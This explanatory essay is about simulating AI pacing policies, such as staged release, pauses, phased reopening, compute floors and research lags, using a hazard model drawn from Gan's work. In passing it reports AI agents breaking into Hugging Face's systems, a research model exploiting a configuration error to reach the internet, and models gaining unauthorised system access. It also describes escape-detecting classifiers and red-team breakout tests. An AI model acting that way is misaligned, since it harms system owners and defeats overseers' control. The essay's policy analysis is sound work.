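# Simulating staged release, pauses and phased reopening of AI systems

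## The policies and what a simulation adds

Staged release, pauses and phased reopening are three ways a company or government can slow down an AI system without forbidding it. They allow time for safety research, for testing or for other people to prepare. They also have downsides, some of which fall on people who had no say in the decision. Before choosing among these policies, a decision-maker can simulate them with a computer model in which developers, attackers, firms, workers and governments respond to each policy. The modeller runs the model without any of the policies, then with each one, and compares the outcomes.

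### Three policies and three cases

In a staged release, a developer gives a new AI system first to a small or selected group of users and then to more, on dates or under conditions set in advance. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as time to invest in reducing risk, such as by watching for malicious use and studying potential harms.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. At first OpenAI had simply withheld the full model; according to MIT Technology Review, the plan to release it in stages came in May. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the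 Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps left time for risk analysis and that findings from the smaller models could guide decisions about the larger ones. For example, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small final increase made it more willing to publish the full model.

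These stages depended more on the version of the model than on the user. Everybody got the weaker versions, while four research organisations examined the full one. For Astra, its 2026 flagship, OpenAI staged access by user, promising the model's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and later to a wider programme for defenders (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

It is hard to say whether the staged release of GPT-2 did any good. At the last stage OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which could mean that the precaution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Some researchers at the time called the staged release a publicity stunt. By August 2019 more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and other developers published larger models before OpenAI finished its release.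 To know what effect the nine-month delay had, one would have to compare it with a 2019 in which OpenAI released the model immediately.

A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity (training, internal use or release), and a company can stop one of these while continuing the others. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, covered only some of its training. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By August, OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might cross the company's highest threshold for cyber danger. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold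 for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

The large run restarted on 28 August. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. "OpenAI's pause" can therefore mean the two-week pause, the eleven-day pause, or the longer hold on a single run, each of which stopped different work.

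A pause can end on a set date or when a laboratory passes a test. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers the second kind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that pacing means giving a laboratory "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, however long that takes. The length of such a pause is therefore a result of the simulation rather than an input.

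Phased reopening means ending a pause in steps, with each step tied to a date or a test. Anthropic did this the same summer, after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. For several weeks it paused the higher-risk environments (practice settings with tasks and a scoring method) in which it trained unreleased models by reinforcement learning. During the pause it built a classifier, a program that flags a model's attempts to probe or escape its surroundings, and installed it in those environments. By 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them and others for a better version of the classifier, with no dates set for reopening them.

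There are almost no written rules for phased reopening. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none gives a complete account of when it may start again. A modeller simulating phased reopening therefore has to invent much of the policy or copy what companies have done.

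### Why the policies need comparing

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about delaying it. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who nearly all feared catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts that they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would help.

The argument for delay is that it gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI systems and gives society more time to prepare. There are several objections to a plain six-month halt. Companies may need six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the halt would change nothing. Chips would keep improving during the halt, so development may leap forward when it ends. A careful developer that stops while a careless one continues gives up its lead, meaning the number of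 months it can delay before a rival overtakes it. Delay also withholds the benefits of AI. An Astral Codex Ten post compares a strict AI regulator to the American drug regulator, which keeps medicines safe but, by the post's estimate, causes hundreds of thousands of deaths through slow approval.

A "surgical pause" is meant to meet these objections through its timing. The leading developers would stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most capable models to study, and resume just before their competitors catch up. With a two-year lead, they could pause for just under two years. But nobody knows how close the dangerous point is, and the size of the lead is also uncertain.

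I think most of the disagreement comes from a few quantities that the two sides estimate differently. These include the length of the lead and the safety yield, which is how much protective knowledge a month of safety research adds. Someone who believes the yield is high and the lead is long will want to pause, while someone who believes the reverse will want to keep going, and both may be reasoning correctly.

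Pauses also differ in how they use a laboratory's resources. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares six rules for slowing a laboratory, two of which pause capability research, the work of making models stronger. Under one, all the laboratory's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) goes to serving customers, and safety research stops too. Only the other achieves what advocates of a pause want, by moving the freed compute to safety research.

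The events of 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". But during the September pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which it fixed before training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is decent evidence, though it comes from the company itself, that a short pause can lead to repairs. However, the dispute is about how much a pause changes the probability of disaster, which can't be calculated from a list of repairs.

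### What a simulation does

A simulation begins with a starting state: how much compute each developer has, how capable its models are, how much it knows about safety, how many attackers there are. Rules of change then turn this month's state into next month's. Furtado (2023), in *Simulation Modeling as a Policy Tool*, gives the general form for a model with many actors:

A(t+1) = f(A(t), E(t))

E(t+1) = g(A(t), E(t))

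Here A(t) is the condition of all the actors at time t, E(t) is the condition of their environment, and f and g are the rules. A policy is a change to the rules, for instance "no capability research from month 6 to month 9". The modeller repeats the run many times with different random events and values for the uncertain quantities, recording the outcomes at the end of each run to get a spread of outcomes for each policy.

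Measuring a policy's effect requires a baseline, which here is the full-speed path, the simulated course of development without the policy. If a tenth of the runs with a pause end in catastrophe, the pause may have halved the danger or doubled it, depending on how often the full-speed runs end that way. Furtado counts the ability to make this comparison among the main attractions of simulation, because a government cannot live through the same years both with and without a vaccination programme.

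Choosing the baseline takes judgement. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and takes 18 months to pass through the takeoff period, which ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. These figures are assumptions that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Real laboratories may already move more slowly than their full speed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a safety review before each stage from research to public release, and concedes that the new requirements slow its releases. A modeller who compares a government's pause with laboratories that always run at full speed will credit the government with delays that the companies would have chosen anyway.

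### The arithmetic of hazard

Catastrophe needs its own arithmetic, because the danger is spread over time. The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding it up over the months gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe P is about 11 percent. P is slightly below H because the later months add risk only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The gap grows with H, and when H is 1, P is 63 percent.

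Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard is the danger of operating a system of a given capability, and it grows with every month spent at that level. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with the capability gained. Safety knowledge lowers both. A pause in training temporarily stops the step hazard, but the state hazard keeps growing if the existing system stays in use.

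Suppose, in the same example with invented numbers, that the whole 0.01 a month is state hazard and a developer pauses training for three months before the year begins. The pause raises H by 0.03 to 0.15, and P to about 14 percent. To break even, safety research during those three months must cut the following year's hazard by a quarter. If half of the year's 0.12 is step hazard instead, the pause adds only 0.015, and a cut of one eighth is enough. If the developer also stops safety research and gives all its compute to customers, there is no cut, and on this measure the pause only adds risk.

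### Four kinds of model

The simplest models are sets of equations for aggregate quantities. One example is Gan's pacing model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which follows a laboratory as it divides compute among customers, capability research and safety research. A reader can trace every result to a few assumptions. But such a model doesn't represent individual people or firms, so any reaction to the policy has to be added as another equation.

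Game-theoretic models focus on how players react to one another. Each player's reward depends on the others' choices as well as its own, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own. This suits questions such as whether a laboratory will delay a release when its rival might not. However, these models include only a few players and usually assume that they calculate better than real ones do.

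In an agent-based model, many actors follow decision rules, and their interactions produce the overall result. An early example is Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become racially segregated. The method suits actors who differ from one another and learn, but Furtado warns that nobody can tell which input changed the result if a model has too much detail, and that a model with too little may omit the mechanism that matters. Furtado also reports an objection to the whole approach, that people do not follow predetermined rules.

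Simulations with language-model agents are one answer to that objection. The program describes a situation to a language model, which plays a person, a firm or an official, and uses the reply as that agent's decision. The agents can respond in ways the modeller never wrote down. But their choices also depend on the model's training and the wording of the description, and finding out why an agent made a choice is harder than reading a written rule.

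### The case for simulating AI policy

The argument for using such tools on AI rules is that people adapt to rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) examines the common practice of sorting AI systems into risk classes and attaching duties to each class. This works if companies behave as they did before the rule, but Paz expects them to split products to stay below a threshold, move functions to another country, or pass the risk on to their customers. Harm then falls where the regulator is looking and rises elsewhere. Finer risk classes will not reveal this, because the harm comes from how companies react to the rule. A simulation lets the regulator test the rule on artificial companies before applying it to real ones.

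A second paper, Paz's *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), draws on a model of why engineering students drop out of university. In that work, a temporary disruption from a teachers' strike led students to leave permanently where the curriculum was rigid. Paz argues that companies adapt to regulation much as students adapt to a curriculum, so the method should carry over. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, but universities have years of records on individual students, and Paz acknowledges that AI governance largely lacks comparable data. Even if the method carries over, its results may therefore deserve much less confidence.

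Paz values simulation for exposing unintended consequences and adaptive responses, not for prediction, and treats the policies that go into it as "hypotheses to be tested" and revised. Furtado explains that a predictive model would have to match data that the modeller had not used to build it. No such data exist for an AI takeoff. A government can still use a simulation to estimate how much safety research a three-month pause would have to produce to be worthwhile, and then ask whether anyone has seen research move that fast.

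## Writing a policy as rules a model can run

A program can't run "a three-month pause" until someone has specified which activities stop. By November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model (the long first phase of training) from November to January, put off the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. It had also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help to build its successors. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described some of these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He was rejecting a stop to frontier development as a whole, which is consistent with pausing particular activities, but the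 word "pause" alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

Others use "pause" for much longer stops. An open letter of March 2023, mentioned in Nautilus, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan for the United States and China to pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want a worldwide halt to development and deployment until the field has "justified confidence" that it can safely continue. They think this could take decades. A model with a single "pause" setting would treat all of these as the same policy.

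To write a policy as rules, a modeller has to specify what stops, what continues, whom the rule covers, what starts and ends it, where the freed compute goes, and what an enforcer would have to observe. Anthropic's delay, for example, stops the pretraining of one model at one company. It ends in January, but Amodei says the company will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by then, so the end depends on both a date and a test. Meanwhile, the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and it reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A modeller still has to assume how the freed chips were used. The delay may have slowed progress very little if they ran experiments for the next model, or added more protection than its six weeks suggest if they went to safety research.

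### Six rules for one laboratory

The most developed set of rules goes back to a blog post of 5 August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Its authors spent "the better part of a week" on it, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. They offer four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it is to require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
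2. Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes.
3. A lag on the models that companies use for AI research, which would have to have finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
4. A cap on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

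The authors would start with the first, which needs the least preparation, and work towards the last, choosing only one of the middle two.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* turns these options into equations. The shares of compute, K, that go to customers, capability research and safety research become i, x and s, which at full speed are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Capability, F, runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It rises at the rate

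dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where φ(F) is the productivity of research done with the help of a model of capability F. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed. Most rules restrict the shares, but a rule can also change which model goes into φ, or cap the hazard.

Gan turns four options into six rules by adding two variants. One is a pause that moves the freed compute to safety research, an idea drawn from Amodei's case for slowing down. The other is a safety floor, which keeps only the safety half of the minimum shares.

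| Rule | Constraint | Setting in Gan's comparison | What an enforcer must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Minimum shares for customers and safety research; capability research gets the rest | x = 7.7%, s = 25% | How the laboratory classifies compute; its published safety research |
| Pause, all compute to customers | x = 0, s = 0, i = 100% | 12 months, from month 10 | That no compute trains or improves models |
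| Pause with safety research | x = 0, s = 55%, i = 45% | 12 months, from month 1.5 | That capability research stops and safety compute does safety research |
| Lag on research models | Research uses the model of some months earlier | 21 months | Which model capability research uses |
| Safety floor | s rises at the expense of i; x stays at 50% | Causes no delay | How the laboratory classifies compute; its published safety research |
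| Ceiling on hazard | Hazard stays at or below a cap | 0.0492 a month for three companies together | The hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Gan assumes that safety knowledge still grows at half its usual speed even in the pause that gives all compute to customers, because a laboratory learns something from studying the models its customers use. In the pause with safety research, the safety share rises elevenfold, but knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast as usual because returns diminish. Setting x to zero in the equations also leaves out two ways around a pause. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might generate training data in advance and use it afterwards, and that human researchers would keep making models cheaper to run.

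Compute floors leave some capability research running, which is hard to tell apart from safety research. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so that a company using its safety compute for capability research would fund that research alone but share the gains with its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which makes the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent and raising it once the arrangement works. Because the safety floor doesn't slow the laboratory at all, comparing it with the compute floors shows how much of their effect comes from extra safety research and how much from slower development.

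Under the lag, researchers work with an older model, but no activity stops and no compute moves. In the program, φ(F(t)) becomes φ(F(t − ℓ)), where ℓ is the lag in months. The program needs a history from before its first month, because a laboratory with a nine-month lag begins with a model nine months old. Gan supplies this history by extending the full-speed path backwards. A real enforcer would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research, perhaps with exceptions for testing and monitoring.

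The ceiling works differently, because the laboratory's permitted speed depends on how dangerous its models are at that moment. In the pacing model the hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Setting λ equal to the cap c and solving for speed gives

dF/dt = (c · e^S − h(F)) / k(F)

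The laboratory moves at this speed, or at its ordinary speed if that is lower, and gives the freed compute to safety research. As S grows, the laboratory may go faster. If the state hazard alone exceeds the cap, no speed can meet it, and the program has to report that the laboratory has broken the rule. A simulation can look up the hazard, but real assessors would have to estimate it in advance, with the company pressing them for a low figure.

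The cap also has to account for how long development takes. The AI Futures Project derives its 1 percent from an example in which three companies have a combined risk of about 40 percent. That is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent per company per month if development takes 18 months. If the rule stretches development to 30 months, the same total allows less than 0.6 percent per company per month. Keeping the cap at 1 percent over the longer period would therefore permit more total risk than in the example.

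All six rules also need a starting point. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to begin now. IFP, an American think tank, would write the start as an if-then rule. Under this rule, if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, companies would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving users and building new applications. In a program, such a rule may start in month 3 of one run and never start in another, while a rule with a calendar date starts at the same time in every run.

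### A waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short version of the lag that covers one company and one use of a new model, and ends automatically. Amodei suggests a legislated wait of 60 to 90 days for all leading companies, which regulators could extend, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek business report. The legal version therefore needs an additional rule for when regulators extend it. It should also start later than the voluntary one, because Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American AI legislation as largely stalled at the end of November, though Democrats were about to take control of Congress. Some of them want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent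 AI, which in a model is a stop with no ending condition.

The modeller must choose when a waiting period starts. The AI Futures Project counts from the end of training. If the period started at the first internal use instead, a laboratory could use up part of it during ordinary testing, or delay its start by testing longer.

A fixed lag slows research more when AI is improving faster. In Gan's equations, with capability following the full-speed path, a 14-day lag cuts the speed of research by about 1 percent at the beginning and by about a quarter at the end, when each model is far better than the one from two weeks before. A 90-day lag cuts it by about 7 percent at the beginning and by more than two thirds at the end. The AI Futures Project considers this one advantage of a lag, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a rule that will hardly slow anything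 if they are right.

### A pause built into chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" on training new frontier models. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. The proposed pause would last about ten years, with both the United States and China taking part. In Mint, Fithian, Holliday and a co-author write that it could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Use of approved models would continue and could grow. Some research could also continue in "scientific preserves", where scientists would use training-capable chips for declared work under international supervision.

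This proposal doesn't fit the current pacing model, because that model has only one stock of compute, which grows at the same rate under every rule. A modeller would need one stock for training-capable compute, which stops growing when the pause begins and shrinks as governments phase out the old chips, and another for inference-only compute, which starts near zero and grows as factories convert. Safety research that involves training models would have to share the preserves.

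The second stock also changes the restart. A laboratory ends an ordinary pause with more compute than when it stopped, but it could end a hardwired pause with much less training compute. How quickly it then catches up would depend on how long factories take to switch back.

The enforcer's task also changes during the pause. At first, inspectors would have to register existing chips and verify that nobody is training on them. Later they could concentrate on newly made chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months of training on more than 100,000 chips, which would be hard to disguise. But the authors concede that the verification tools are still in development, so they shouldn't be available in the first month of a model.

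### A release by groups and dates

A staged release can leave training and internal use alone and restrict only who may use the finished model. The simplest way to write it is a date for each group of users:

a_g(t) = 1 if t ≥ d_g, and 0 otherwise

Here a_g is the access of group g, and d_g is the month in which it begins. In an invented example, outside testers get the AI system in month 0, companies that run hospitals and power grids in month 1, other businesses in month 3 and everybody else in month 6. To make a stage depend on a condition, the modeller replaces its date with a test, such as whether earlier users have repaired the flaws the AI system found. Whoever enforces the rule has to know who the users are. The pacing model can't represent such a rule either, because it treats all customers as one group.

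Access can also end. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) recounts that soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. A program couldn't reproduce this if it only let a_g go from 0 to 1, or if it sorted users by occupation without recording their nationality.

### Matching policies on cost

Suppose a modeller compares a twelve-month pause with a nine-month lag and finds that the pause prevents more catastrophes. This may be only because the pause delays development more. If delay helps at all, the strictest policy will tend to look best in any comparison that ignores the policies' downsides.

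*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* avoids this by adjusting the rules until they use the same amount of lead. The lead used, D, is the longest delay at any level of capability:

D = max over F of [t(F) − t₀(F)]

where t₀(F) is the month in which the laboratory reaches capability F at full speed, and t(F) is the month in which it does so under the rule. If a laboratory reaches some halfway point 12 months late but catches up and finishes only 8 months late, it has used 12 months of lead, because a rival could have overtaken it in the middle.

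Gan allows each rule 12 months. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. To use up the year, the lag has to be 21 months rather than the nine originally proposed. A fair comparison may therefore involve policies that nobody has proposed, so the original versions are worth running as well.

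Matching on lead also leaves out the safety floor, which uses no lead because only customers lose by it. Measuring what customers lose would bring it into the comparison, but this requires a stated period. Under one policy in Gan's paper, customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the service value over two years but only 13 percent of it over five. A ten-year pause that binds both the United States and China can't be matched on lead either, because neither country is waiting for the other to overtake it.

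The match also holds only under the assumptions that produced it. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the floors, the pauses and the lag still use 12 months, because they fix the laboratory's compute or its research model without regard to danger. The ceiling then uses 25 months, because it makes the laboratory wait until its models are safe enough. Someone who cares most about the hazard will think the rule is working, even though the delay will alarm anyone whose priority is staying ahead of a rival.

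Gan's two pauses have the same lead but begin eight and a half months apart. If the pause with safety research does better, the reason could be the research or the earlier start. Separating these effects would require starting both pauses in the same month.

### Errors that favour one policy

One error is to give every company the same full-speed baseline. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new model for research, so a legally required wait of 60 days adds 46 days at Anthropic and 60 at a company with no such practice.

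Another error is to assume perfect compliance for one policy and not for the others. The pacing model uses this assumption for all six rules, which is consistent but makes the rules that are hardest to police look better than they are. Adding a realistic detail to only one rule would bias the comparison. For example, the AI Futures Project assumes that a 25 percent share for safety research produces as much capability progress as an extra 5 percent for capability research, even if everyone obeys. At the same ratio, the 55 percent in Gan's pause with safety research would be equivalent to 11 percent for capability research, more than the 7.7 percent that the compute floors explicitly allow. Counting this side effect of safety research for the floors but not for the pause would make the pause look much stricter than it is.

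The choice of end date can mislead even more. On Gan's full-speed path, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. Suppose a laboratory pauses for the first 3 months, learns nothing, and then follows the same path. If the modeller stops counting at month 18 in both runs, the pause appears to cut the probability from 75 percent to about 30, because the most dangerous months now come after the count ends. If the modeller instead counts until both runs reach the same capability, the probability returns to 75 percent, plus a little for the 3 months of waiting.

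## Modelling a pause and the restart after it

The pacing model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tracks one laboratory's compute, capability and safety knowledge month by month, and is small enough to run in a spreadsheet. A pause sets the share of compute for capability research to zero for some months. How the laboratory uses the freed compute during the pause, and how fast it proceeds afterwards, can matter as much as the length of the pause.

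### One laboratory, month by month

The clock starts when AI fully automates software engineering, and t counts the months from there. Compute doubles every six months under every policy:

K(t) = K₀ · 2^(t/6)

As before, x and s are the shares for capability and safety research, 50 and 5 percent at full speed. Capability, F, grows at the rate

dF/dt = θ · 10^F · √(xK)

The factor 10^F represents how much AI systems speed up AI research. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the scale as at the start. Gan sets the constant θ so that the full-speed path takes 18 months. Because research speed depends on both compute and capability, it is 28 times as high at the end as at the start, and the laboratory reaches the halfway point only at month 15.1.

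Safety knowledge, S, starts at 0 and grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ · [½ + ½ · √(s / 0.05)]

Here σ is the safety yield, which Gan puts at 0.0861 a month. A month of research at the usual 5 percent share adds that much to S and reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. A laboratory that gives everything to safety research, 20 times the usual share, adds to S only 2.74 times as fast.

The hazard equation is the one behind the ceiling rule, with h for state hazard and k for step hazard:

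λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Gan works backwards to h and k from an assumed 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, which is equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally. Three quarters of the total hazard comes from the upper half of the capability scale, which is why so much of the danger falls in the last three months. Most of the results that follow depend on this timing, which in turn depends on a capability scale that nobody has measured.

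The equations give this full-speed path:

| Month | Capability, F | Hazard per month, λ | Hazard still ahead, A | Hazard of standing still, w | Value of a month's pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.103 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.914 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
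| 17 | 0.75 | 0.366 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.197 | 0 | 0.598 | −0.598 |

If the hazard stayed at its final level, a catastrophe within one month would be about 70 percent likely. Gan stops counting at F = 1, assuming that an AI still under human control at that point can help align its successors.

### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the laboratory stops capability research for a month and then carries on as before, passing each level of capability at the same speed as on the full-speed path. The pause adds a month of the current system's state hazard, w, to the total. In the same month, safety research adds m to the stock of knowledge, which lowers every later hazard by roughly the fraction m. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the pause saves mA. Its net value is

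v = mA − w

At the start of the scenario, m is 0.0861, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so the value is 0.117.

A longer pause needs a correction, because w shrinks as knowledge grows and each further month protects against a smaller remainder. Over δ months, cumulative hazard changes by

ΔH = −v · (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

For 12 months, the fraction is 7.48, so the whole pause lowers H about seven and a half times as much as its first month does. H falls by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose the yield so that this pause would produce the 40 percent, so the example checks the arithmetic but doesn't show whether a real pause would work that well.

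The formula is more useful in reverse. A pause at the start reduces danger whenever m is greater than w/A, which is 0.0017. A month of research would have to remove only about 0.17 percent of later hazard, a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. Someone who thinks an early pause would increase the danger in this model has to believe that safety research is almost worthless, or that the current system is much more dangerous, compared with its successors, than Gan assumes. It doesn't help to believe that AI is less dangerous overall, since that lowers w and A together. (Rivals and lost benefits may still be good reasons to oppose the pause.)

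The value of a pause falls every month and turns negative at month 15.9. About two thirds of the danger still lies ahead at that point, but a month of safety research removes only about 0.08 of it, and a month with the current system in use adds slightly more than that. The date depends slightly on how the laboratory uses its freed compute. If it gives the freed research compute to safety research, a month of pause at the start is worth 0.255 and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it gives all the freed compute to customers, pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

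These dates apply to a pause in capability research alone. If the laboratory also stopped using its strongest system, w would fall. At month 17, for example, a month of safety research at the usual share reduces the hazard by 0.057, while standing still adds 0.183, so the laboratory would have to remove more than two thirds of the state hazard for a pause to break even. It might do this by withdrawing the system from most users, though researchers would still need access.

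A later pause can be better than an early one if stronger systems make safety research more productive, a possibility Gan takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or if knowledge about weak systems doesn't carry over well to strong ones. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety. If the yield of safety research triples over the 18 months, the best time to start is still month 0. If half the knowledge fades along the way, the best start is month 2.1, but the gain over starting immediately is negligible. When both happen, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, about 3 more than the 44.8 from pausing immediately.

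A limit on monthly hazard can require an even later pause. If both assumptions hold and the limit is 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard below the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little knowledge that lasts until the dangerous months, and a later one starts after the hazard has already exceeded the limit.

The best length for a pause is either zero or the longest that the lead allows, provided that the laboratory afterwards repeats its original path and only the total hazard counts. If some knowledge fades, a short pause can make things worse where a long one would help, so a modeller who tries only short pauses could miss the benefit of a long one.

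### When safety research yields nothing

Slowing down can also increase the danger. If safety research produces no knowledge and the laboratory never stops completely, cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where t′(F) is the time spent per unit of capability and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The second integral is the same at any speed, because the laboratory takes the same steps. The first grows with every extra month. A slower laboratory therefore faces more danger and gains nothing in return.

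With the compute floors, the laboratory takes 30 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. The lag on research models raises the probability by 16.8 points because it slows the laboratory most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous.

The next table compares all six rules from the previous section, with and without productive safety research:

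| Rule | Change at Gan's fitted yield (points) | Change at zero yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | +5.4 |
| Pause with safety research | −54.8 | −4.9 |
| Safety floor | −29.1 | 0 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Ceiling on hazard | −10.5 | Laboratory can't meet it |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | +16.8 |

All the changes are measured from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan scales the hazards down to keep that starting point when the yield is zero. Without this adjustment, a laboratory that ran at full speed and learned nothing about safety would face a 99.6 percent probability of catastrophe, and no rule would change it by more than half a percentage point.

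At the fitted yield, the two best rules move a lot of compute into safety research early. The pause in which the laboratory still serves customers lasts as long as the other pause but achieves less than a quarter as much. It starts later, and the laboratory learns more slowly during it.

The ceiling's result is more surprising, because it is the only rule that limits danger directly. It caps the probability at about 5 percent in any single month, but the laboratory spends many months at that level, and the total reaches 64.5 percent. A ceiling on monthly hazard limits total risk only weakly, and over 30 months this one would permit up to 77 percent.

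### Restarting at full effort

Both pauses in the table reduce the danger even at zero yield, although the formula for a month's value predicts an increase. The formula assumes that the laboratory continues at its old speed, but in the full model compute keeps growing during the pause, and the laboratory restarts with half of a much larger stock.

After a 12-month pause at the start, it has four times as much compute and, because of the square root, does research twice as fast as it would have done at the same capability. If it would have reached some level of capability in month t₀, it now reaches it in month

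t = 12 · log₂(2^(t₀/12) + 1)

It therefore finishes in month 23.2 instead of month 18, only 5.2 months late, and crosses the dangerous upper half in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. At zero yield, where nobody learns anything about safety, waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, but the faster passage afterwards removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls by 4.7 percentage points.

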